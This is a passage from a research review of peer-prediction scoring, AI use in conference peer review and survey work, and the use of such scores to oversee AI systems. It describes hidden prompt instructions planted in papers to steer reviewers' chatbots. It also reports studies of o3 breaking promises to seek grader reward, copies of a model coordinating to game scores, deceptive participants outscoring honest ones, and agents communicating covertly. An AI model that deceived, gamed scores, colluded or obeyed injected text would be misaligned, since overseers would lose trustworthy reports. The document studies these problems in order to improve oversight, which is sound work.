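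Qiu and colleagues criticize majority voting for depending on a truthful majority, and point out that their method often works with one honest and one deceptive participant. That is an advantage over voting, which ends in a tie. But a deceptive participant in a pair has no like-minded peer, so the result doesn't extend to larger groups. The first theorem doesn't rule out the reversal either. It shows that honesty is the best response when the others are honest. Its claim about other equilibria assumes that the scoring model learns to interpret dishonest answers correctly, but Mistral's weights were fixed.

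Adding participants helped when most of them were honest. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the scores predicted honesty better with 16 participants than with 8, 4 or 2. Combining several scoring models also helped slightly, raising R² (the share of variation in honesty that the scores explain) by at most about 0.04 over the best model in the combination. The combination worked best when each model's weight was inversely proportional to its size, which gives SmolLM-135M about 52 times the weight of a 7-billion-parameter model. Some other weightings made the combination worse than its best model alone.

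Choosing a weighting or a scoring model requires some labelled data. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several scoring models on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that does best. The method can then run without labels if the chosen model works equally well on harder tasks where nobody knows the answers.

One run on about 37,000 questions, with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, takes 20 to 80 hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, or 10 to 40 hours per participant. An LLM judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 hours for one participant. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of participants, so the larger groups that resist deception better also need much more compute.

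### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use mutual predictability for a different purpose. Instead of scoring answers from several participants, they have one pretrained model label a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

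α · Σ log Pr(label *i* | item *i*, all other labelled items) − number of contradictions.

The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Contradictions are simple logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the total and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

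The first term subtracts no baseline, so labelling every item "true" can score very well. The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, the search almost always ended with the same label on every item.

Models that Wen and colleagues trained on ICM's labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct labels. Accuracy was 77.0% against 78.1% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, and training on labels from individual human annotators gave 65.5%. They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average, it matched a version trained on production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety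 and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had not learned to associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. The original algorithm also has to fit all the labelled items into the model's context window, so for long conversations they replaced the prompt with repeated fine-tuning.

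ICM has no independent peers and offers no incentive for honesty. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats both ICM and debate between models as searches for the most coherent behaviour according to a pretrained model. The results therefore depend on the pretrained model, and a consistent set of false labels could score as well as a true set if both were equally coherent according to that model. Wen and colleagues did not test models that had learned to deceive.

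Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found similar problems when no deception was involved. They tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute, and several methods that read a model's internal activations. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. No method was reliable when some other feature was more prominent than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when some questions had no definite answer.

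## Observations from real reviewing, labelling and surveys

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew which work was bad because they had made it bad themselves. Conference organisers and people who buy labels don't know this, but they can run a detector, set a trap or ask people what they did. At one conference in 2026, estimated model use among reviewers who were banned from using models was 52% with a detector, 1.5% with a trap and 22.5% when reviewers were asked.

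### Estimates for ICLR and ICML

According to a retrospective by ICLR (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for that year's conference. Pangram, which sells a detector of machine-written text, labelled 15,899 of the reviews as fully AI-generated, which is the source of the 21% estimate mentioned earlier. It found some AI involvement, including editing, in over half. To check for false alarms, Pangram also ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The detector labelled about one in 1,000 of them as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated.

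That check is good evidence that the software rarely flags text written without a model. It can't show how often the software labels a review "fully AI-generated" when a person made the judgments and a model rewrote the prose, because the 2022 reviews include no such cases. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with its own labels, which allow only "AI-generated" or "human-written".

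ICML 2026, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, assigned each main-track reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The other let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report several measures of the reviewers' behaviour in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

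| Measure | Under the ban | Where limited use was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Review contained phrases that organisers had planted for models to repeat | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewer admitted using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewer admitted a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Pangram did not classify the review as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The planted phrases catch only reviewers who give a model the paper's file and paste in what it writes. The admissions come from an anonymous survey answered by 1,486 of the nearly 20,000 committee members, and the organisers excluded reviewers they had already caught. The survey figures are more likely too low than too high, since few people would falsely admit to breaking a rule. Pangram's figures come from 500 reviews under each policy, all by randomly assigned reviewers. These figures include reviews that mix human and machine text, so a permitted grammar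 checker might account for some of them.

None of these figures measures low effort. Among reviewers who used a model, 74% used it to polish their text and 67% to understand the paper. The uses closest to shirking were less common. Of the reviewers allowed limited use, 16% admitted having a model draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Those who admitted doubtful uses often mentioned their workload, and one said the model may have changed their final judgment.

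The choice of policy hardly affected papers' acceptance rates or scores. The organisers moved a random tenth of the papers whose authors had agreed to either policy to the ban. They accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest. On 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, the average scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.07.

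This result puts a tighter bound on the effect of the policy than on the effect of using a model, because many reviewers ignored their policy. If the ban changed only 13% of reviews, as the detector results suggest, using a model could shift a reviewer's score by up to half a point in either direction. If it changed 69% of them, as the survey suggests, the most it could shift the score is about a tenth of a point.

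Papers under the permissive policy received reviews about 7% longer. Area chairs, who each oversee a set of papers and their reviewers, rated those reviews slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference. The comparison within the 940 papers found no difference in rated quality. Longer reviews tended to get better ratings, as in the NeurIPS experiment with padded reviews, so the ratings are a weak test of whether the reviews contained more information.

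### Enforcement, appeals and mistakes

ICLR (2025) allowed reviewers to use models but required them to disclose the use and take responsibility for what the model wrote. ICLR ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had labelled as entirely machine-written. The area chairs treated this as one sign of possible low quality, much like an unusually short review. The organisers said they did not want to penalise reviewers who had formed sound judgments and used a model only for the writing. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews lose their place in the reviewing pool.

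ICML punished the use itself. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers found violations:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's file that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases and had a person inspect every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

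The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is below one in ten billion. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. The method protects against false accusations far better than a style detector does, but it misses many violations. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Reviewers could also remove the instruction or edit the output, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

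The organisers found model use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. Of these people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted a paper. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to these reciprocal reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the 795 reviews, so some area chairs had to look for replacements. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews. They later corrected their announcement, which had described all 506 people as reciprocal reviewers.

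NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in papers, and these confused some honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes one case. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, sometimes converts papers to Word files, which can make hidden text visible. He assumed that a paper's authors had planted the instruction and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second one. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the authors. Auer also objected to the use of hidden instructions because it treats reviewers as suspects.

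The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, applied a detector to its submissions. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the chairs rejected 178 papers, normally with no appeal. For another 123, they requested evidence such as a version history showing that the ideas predated the model's edits.

The Pangram software divides a text into passages and reports the share it considers AI-generated, and the results depended heavily on the passage length setting. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or more, but only 12.7% did with passages of about 100 words. The chairs used the shorter passages to reduce false accusations, accepting that they would miss more machine-written papers. Headline estimates such as ICLR's 21% depend on similar choices.

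Invented references are easier to verify, but ICLR's checking software often made mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore looked at each paper it flagged, and authors could appeal mistaken rejections.

### Hidden text from authors

Some authors have planted instructions in their papers, hoping that a reviewer's chatbot will write a favourable review. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a social media post and a research paper from late 2024, both of which aimed to expose the weakness. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews* (2025) credits Zhicheng Lin with the first systematic evidence that authors were doing this in real papers. ICLR 2026 explicitly forbade the practice. It is unclear how common it is, and the blog post urges conferences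 to search their submissions to find out.

Hidden text could also distort a peer prediction score. An author's hidden instruction may affect every review that a chatbot writes from the same file, so two reviewers who never read the paper could praise the same points. The organisers' hidden phrases would have a similar effect, because two reviews copied from chatbots might share a pair of phrases that appears with no other paper, like the secret code words in the earlier example. A conference that used both hidden phrases and peer prediction would need to remove its phrases from the reviews before computing the scores.

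### Paid workers and survey participants

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model on a text summarization task. Later estimates vary with the method and the participants. Stafford and colleagues suspected about 21% of their focus group participants because of similarities in their text. Rilla and colleagues saw up to 45% of participants copy or paste something, which is an upper limit because people also copy text for innocent reasons.

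In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and directly compared conditions across five groups of about 50. They suspected participants of using a model if they copied a passage from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using one.

| Platform and version of the survey | Suspected of using a model |
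|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, copy and paste disabled | at least 27.5% |

The difference between platforms is far too large to be chance, but the differences within Prolific could be. With 50 people, an observed 8% is compatible with a true rate of 2 to 19%, and an observed 0% with a rate of up to 7%. The survey therefore doesn't show whether length or a polite request matters. Xu and Malkin still recommend the request because it may have some effect and makes the researchers' expectations clear.

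Disabling copy and paste may have reduced model use, but the researchers had to judge that group by hand, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others. Disabling pasting also did not produce good data. In 29% of cases, workers answered open-ended questions with just "yes" or "no" or with something irrelevant, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% of responses had no keystroke records, perhaps because those workers had disabled the code that blocked pasting.

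Nobody knows which participants used a model, and Xu and Malkin devised their criteria after inspecting the same responses. But other evidence suggests that the suspected users were careless. Only 67% of them passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the others. The chatbots that the researchers tried all passed it, so the suspected users probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves and used a model only where they had to write.

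The suspected answers were also more similar to each other. On one question, their average similarity was 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.35 for the other answers. They were longer too, with a median of 31 words against 12, and mentioned four themes instead of one. Paying participants for giving answers that resemble other participants' would therefore have favoured the suspected answers.

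The conditioned score for labels is meant to prevent this, but its detection tests never included more than 20% copiers. If the figure of 84% is roughly right, most peers on Mechanical Turk would be copiers, and nobody has shown that the method works with that many. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the first group also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, and peer prediction is least reliable when participants coordinate.

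Browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey without anyone copying text, were not yet widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data. In February 2026, they tested three agents. Google's Gemini refused all 90 attempts. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 attempts, but Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. In nearly all the surveys they completed, the agents identified themselves as AI when asked. Xu and Malkin did not test agents instructed to lie about this, which workers could do to avoid detection.

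### Feedback on vague reviews

Careless reviewing predates chatbots. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) notes that authors at a 2023 computational linguistics conference flagged 12.9% of the reviews they received as poor, mainly for vague criticism. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. Peer prediction would have given that reviewer little credit, because no other reviewer mentioned the flaw.

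Thakkar and colleagues built a system that finds vague comments and prompts the reviewer to improve them. They tested it at ICLR 2025 in a randomised trial covering 44,831 reviews. They divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, the system analysed it alongside the paper to find vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

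Five language models, all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced feedback on each review. Two drafted comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed errors and trivial complaints, and the last put the result into a standard format. The system then ran automatic checks, such as whether the feedback did more than repeat the review. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it. Processing a review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

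The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, usually with three or four comments each. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group over the same period, so the feedback prompted roughly one reviewer in six to revise. Those who revised added 80 words on average. Across everyone selected for feedback, including those who ignored it, reviews grew by an average of only 14 words more than in the control group.

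The evidence on quality is narrower. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The revisions were also longer, which may have swayed the judges. The trial therefore supports the claim that reviewers who take the advice write more specific reviews, but it does not measure how much the average review improved.

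Of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Authors wrote about 6% longer replies to selected reviews, perhaps because those reviews gave them more to answer.

More specific text did not always mean more thought. One reviewer had complained that a proof needed a strong assumption. After the system's feedback, the reviewer cited two earlier papers and an appendix that dealt with the case where the assumption fails. Another had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks, and added two questions suggested by the system to the review word for word. Thakkar and colleagues count both as successful revisions, but only the first contains anything new from the reviewer.

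The system works as an LLM judge, assessing each review against the paper rather than against other reviews. It was not built to pick out the worst reviewers. It judged only 12% of the selected reviews good enough to need no feedback, so receiving a comment was no sign of unusual carelessness. The feedback would also cause a problem for a conference that used peer prediction, because if several reviewers of a paper adopted similar suggestions from the same model, their reviews would overlap more even if none of them had looked at the paper again.

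### Authorship and informativeness

A detector of machine-written text and a peer prediction score would give very different results for the same reviews. The table shows the expected results, assuming the peer's review is careful.

| Review | Authorship detector | Peer prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, written without a model | Clears it | High |
| Careful, polished by a model | Sometimes flags it | High |
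| Careless, written without a model | Clears it | Low |
| Copied from a chatbot | Usually flags it | Often high, unless the organiser conditions on what a model would write |

Findings differ on how often detectors flag human reviews that a model has polished. Kim and colleagues report that Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they frequently labelled such reviews as machine-written. In a test by the NeurIPS chairs, Pangram flagged none of the texts that a model had only edited, but the test used just ten passages. In the laboratory, rewording a human review with GPT-4o barely changed its GEM score, so a peer prediction score should be fairer than a detector to people who use a model to improve their English. It would be worse at enforcing a ban on model use, because a review copied from a strong model can contain plenty of information about the paper and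 so score well.

ICLR's procedure deals with part of this problem by leaving the judgment of quality to an area chair. But if area chairs look hardest at reviews that the detectors flag, they may miss a vague review that someone wrote by hand. They could use low peer prediction scores to find such reviews.

No conference or platform appears to have used peer prediction on written text in practice, whether to pay people, rank them or flag their work. Public accounts of reviewing at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI describe detectors, planted phrases, ratings by area chairs and model-written feedback, but not peer-prediction scores. Some conferences may have used it without announcing it, since *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* points out that they rarely disclose this kind of automation.

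A trial would be fairly easy to arrange. ICML already has several reviews of each paper, and area chairs have rated many of those reviews. Researchers could compute the scores afterwards, adjust for review length and compare them with the ratings, without affecting anyone's paper.

### How people respond to detectors

Once a detector carries a penalty, people have a reason to change how they write. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model this choice. An author decides how much of a text to delegate to a language model and how much to edit the result. The detector flags the text if one feature, such as the number of stock phrases, exceeds a threshold. The author maximises

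quality of the text − penalty if flagged − cost of own writing − cost of editing.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector can increase model use rather than reduce it. In the following invented example, the detector is strict enough to flag both the author's own style and the model's.

| | Writes alone | Delegates to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ideas | 5 | 7 |
| Harm from stock phrases | −1 | −4 |
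| Cost of writing | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Total without a detector** | **3.5** | **3** |
| Cost of removing the phrases | −2.5 | −4.2 |
| **Total with a detector, phrases removed** | **2** | **2.8** |

Without a detector, the author writes alone, because the model's stock phrases do too much harm and removing them takes more effort than it is worth. With a detector and a heavy penalty, the author has to remove such phrases whether or not the model wrote the draft. The phrases were the model's main drawback, so delegating becomes the better choice. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because an author who edits the text avoids it.

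A detector can also make texts worse, even if it penalises something undesirable. Suppose it flags only text written almost entirely by a model, and editing takes a lot of effort. An author whose model writes better arguments than they do may then write more of the text alone, and the result may have fewer stock phrases but weaker arguments. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that detectors never increase model use if authors cannot edit away the feature being detected, but current detectors do not meet that condition.

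The model assumes that authors know exactly where the threshold lies, but real reviewers do not know this. Its clearest prediction is that the penalised feature will become more common when language models arrive and less common once people look for it. Jagadeesan and colleagues found this pattern in abstracts of computer science papers, where many more style words rose and then fell in frequency between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier three-year period they examined. The later fall may be because authors learned to avoid suspicious words, but newer language models may also use them less.

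At ICML, random assignment to the ban raised the share of reviews that Pangram classified as human-written from 35% to 48%. The ban therefore changed the reviews, but it is unclear from these figures how far reviewers stopped using a model or just edited its output more carefully. Some survey respondents already considered the planted phrases obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around them.

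Under peer prediction, a reviewer who wanted a high score without reading the paper could ask a chatbot which criticisms other reviewers were likely to make. Without conditioning, the score might reward this and so increase model use. It is unknown whether this would happen, because the reviewers in the experiments wrote their reviews without knowing they would be scored this way.

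## From the experiments to the oversight of AI systems

A conference can ask a second person to read a paper, but someone overseeing an AI system more capable than themselves usually needs another AI system to supply the peer response. The scores are then useful only if the second system has done the same task, reports honestly, and makes mistakes independently of the first. The overseer must also consider what happens once the first system learns how the score works.

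### Errors that models share

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a statistic that allows for how accurate the models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of questions, and both would be right on nearly all of those. If they instead agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

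*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing a peer from another developer therefore helps less than one might hope.

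Newer models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were right just 66% of the time. The next table uses these figures to estimate roughly how often a peer would agree with a frontier model that is right 92% of the time.

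| Peer | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 92% | 8% |
| Another frontier model | 96% | 60% |
| Open-weight model | 67% | 45% |

Disagreement from another frontier model is still strong evidence of a mistake, because frontier models rarely disagree with a correct answer. But about 60% of mistakes would go undetected. The open-weight peer is nearly independent, but it is wrong so often that its disagreement is only weak evidence of a mistake. An overseer needs peers that are both independent and accurate, and these requirements conflict among frontier models.

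Adding more peers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and no number of judges could be worth more than 1.8. Mixing strong and weak models helps by this measure. Hossain and colleagues raised the value of six frontier judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five open-weight ones. However, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

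Models' errors are also correlated on open-ended questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 when small models estimate unfamiliar quantities.

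Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. The correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8%. A peer prediction score will reward such a failure if the models give the same wrong answer, whereas if their wrong answers differ, the overseer could at least take the low scores as a warning.

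None of these studies computed peer prediction scores, and some of the correlation comes from hard questions or faulty answer keys. Shared mistakes are less of a problem for detecting low effort than for detecting falsehood, since a model that makes a common mistake may still have worked through the question. But shared mistakes make a high score much weaker evidence that an answer is true.

Peers can also lose their independence by communicating. METR (2026), a third-party evaluator of AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board.

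### A wrong majority and a right minority

If most peers make the same mistake or tell the same lie, an answer that repeats it predicts their answers well, while a truthful answer may not. That happened in the test with Mistral 7B as the scoring model, where deceptive participants scored higher once they made up half of the group.

The reversal does not always happen. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest participants kept their lead when two of the four participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. In every mix they tried with SmolLM-360M, a participant also did better on average by being honest than by switching to deception while the others stayed as they were. In a separate check with six participants from different model families, half honest and half deceptive, smaller scoring models again separated the two groups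 better. However, an overseer without labelled examples cannot know whether a scoring model will behave like SmolLM or like Mistral.

A minority of models is right often enough to matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the 98.4% figure overstates the models' combined knowledge.

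A test of majority voting is too narrow to support the study's conclusion that no method without labels can recover these answers. Peer prediction can in principle do better than a vote, but only if the scoring model allows for popular mistakes, as the earlier trick-puzzle example showed.

A reviewer gets credit for an original discovery only if another reviewer might have made it too. Suppose that 1% of papers contain a fatal error, and that a careful reviewer spots it 5% of the time. Once one reviewer reports the error, the chance that a second reviewer also reports it rises from 0.05% to 5%. With an accurate scoring model, the first reviewer earns 4.6 nats if the second confirms the error and loses 0.05 if not, for an average of 0.18. A routine objection that applies to half of all papers, and that 60% of reviewers raise when it applies, earns slightly more, an average of 0.19 nats.

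So the rare discovery earns nearly as much as the routine objection on average, but in 19 out of 20 comparisons it slightly lowers the score. Comparing the report with 20 peers would give the discovery a 64% chance of being confirmed at least once. A discovery that no peer could make earns nothing, however many peers there are. This is a serious limitation for overseeing systems that know more than anyone else, because they are often useful for what they alone know.

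### Work that only one agent has done

The experiments used tasks that are easy to repeat. Even the longer answers that Qiu and colleagues scored were usually 300 to 1,000 words. An AI agent may instead spend days on a piece of software or a research project, and a second attempt could take as much work as the first. Computing the score takes little time by comparison.

Robertson's scheme for rerunning a single worker doesn't require a second system, but it needs even more runs. With 50 equally common types of result, the worker would have to do an average of 50 new tasks before one matched the first. Dividing software projects into only 50 kinds would also be crude.

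Copies of one model also share its blind spots. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied teams of identical models and found that they failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of the excess arose because some cases were hard for every copy. This shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. For the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, the actual rate was 1.66 times higher than that prediction. Using different models would remove this additional excess but leave the shared difficulty.

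Two pieces of good work may also have little text in common. Two engineers can fix the same fault with entirely different code, and two researchers can reach the same result by different routes. A text-based score would be low in both cases, but comparing what the programs do, or the final results, might still find a match.

An overseer could repeat a random tenth of the tasks, which adds about 10% to the cost. If the agent doesn't know which tasks will be repeated, a reward ten times as large keeps its average incentive the same. However, the score could not be used to detect bad work in the nine tenths of tasks that aren't repeated.

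It may be more practical to have two other models review the finished work separately. The peer prediction score would then apply to their reviews, which are easy to repeat, and the reviews would be the basis for judging the agent. This is close to the original use in peer review and has the same weaknesses. Both reviewers may miss the same flaw, or repeat the agent's account of what it did. Conditioning the score on that account would help with the second problem.

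### Models that pursue the score

The theorems assume that participants try to maximise their scores, but in nearly all the experiments the models had no information about their scores and no incentive to raise them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory alone would suggest the method works only on models trained with the score as their reward. These experiments therefore don't test the theorems' main prediction, and their finding that scores separated good work from bad needs another explanation.

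Training can produce models that pursue high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's had the grader reward honesty and the leadership prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

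| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise close to 87% of the time even before the fine-tuning. The larger change was that it became honest when it believed the grader favored honesty. That might seem like good news for peer prediction, which is designed to reward honesty.

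But real scores differ from the true mutual information, and a model can learn during training where they differ. Even Robertson and Koyejo's fixed context markers, which nobody had optimised, raised TVD-MI scores on the Reddit summaries. A model rewarded after each of a million attempts could find a much more effective way to raise its score.

Copies of one model could also coordinate without exchanging messages. The reviewers in the earlier example needed a secret list of code words, but copies with the same training don't need one because they can all learn the same rule, such as always mentioning the third number in the document. This detail would be specific to each item, so it would raise the score without real work. Conditioning would help only if the scoring model could predict the detail from the document.

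Training cannot easily correct a model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards. As Højmark and colleagues point out, such a model behaves like a well-intentioned one wherever the grader rewards the right behaviour, so both receive the same reward. The two differ only where the grader is wrong or absent, and an overseer who can't check the answers may not recognise those cases.

The training experiment avoids most of this pressure because Qiu and colleagues collected and scored all the answers before training began. They also report that models trained this way receive higher scores afterwards from the scoring model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and that deceptively trained models receive lower scores. A stronger test would let a model generate new answers over many rounds and measure both accuracy and score. If the score kept rising after accuracy stopped improving, the model would be exploiting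 the scoring model's errors.

Until someone runs that test, it is safer to keep the score out of training and use it only for monitoring. Even then, a model may not ignore the score. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor during deployment as a kind of grader, and a model that learned in training to look for graders may look for monitors too.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 items, 100 of them bad, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the 900 good ones are flagged by mistake. That makes 45 false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the share of bad items caught is

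Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of good items below the threshold. The table applies this to TVD-MI's best and worst results for pairs of responses in Robertson and Koyejo's experiments, and to the later ranking of whole agents on medical summaries.

| Test | AUC | Bad ones caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
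|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.544 | 7 | 45 | 13% |
| Reddit summaries | 0.77 | 27 | 45 | 38% |
| Agents, averaged over many medical summaries | 0.983 | 91 | 45 | 67% |

Flagging at random would be correct 10% of the time, so the score for peer reviews is barely better than chance. The score for Reddit summaries is much better than chance but still misses 73 bad items. The last row covers 1,000 agents instead of 1,000 items and shows how much averaging helps if an agent is consistently bad. Averaging offers no protection against an agent that behaves well almost all the time.

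Robertson and Koyejo calculated the item-level figures for pairs of responses in which at least one was faithful, so the figures apply most directly when the overseer already trusts the peer and doubts only the other response. If the peer comes from the same pool, one good item in ten will have a bad peer and may be flagged because of it. At the same threshold, false alarms for Reddit summaries would rise from 45 to about 65. Comparing each item with several peers would reduce this problem, but the published figures don't show by how much.

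Rare failures are even harder to detect. If only 10 items in 1,000 are bad, a detector with an AUC of 0.77 flags about 3 of them along with 50 good ones, so about one flag in 19 is correct.

A score this weak does not justify punishing anyone or rejecting an answer automatically, but it can help decide which items people check. In the Reddit example, an overseer who checks the 72 flagged items finds 27 bad ones, while checking 72 at random would find about 7. The overseer should also check a random sample of the unflagged items, because about 8% of them are bad. The sample would show roughly how many bad items the score misses and whether the score has stopped working, for instance because a model has learned to avoid low scores.

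Having a person check low-scoring reports also treats original work more fairly than a penalty would. A report can score low because it is empty, because it is false, or because it is the only one to contain an important discovery, and a person may be able to tell which. But the person may not be competent to judge, which is the problem that led to the use of scores. Since a flag doesn't show why a report scored low, it would be more useful to show the person which of its statements the other reports contradict or leave out. Methods that compare reports statement by statement could do this.

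### Whether a weak overseer is enough

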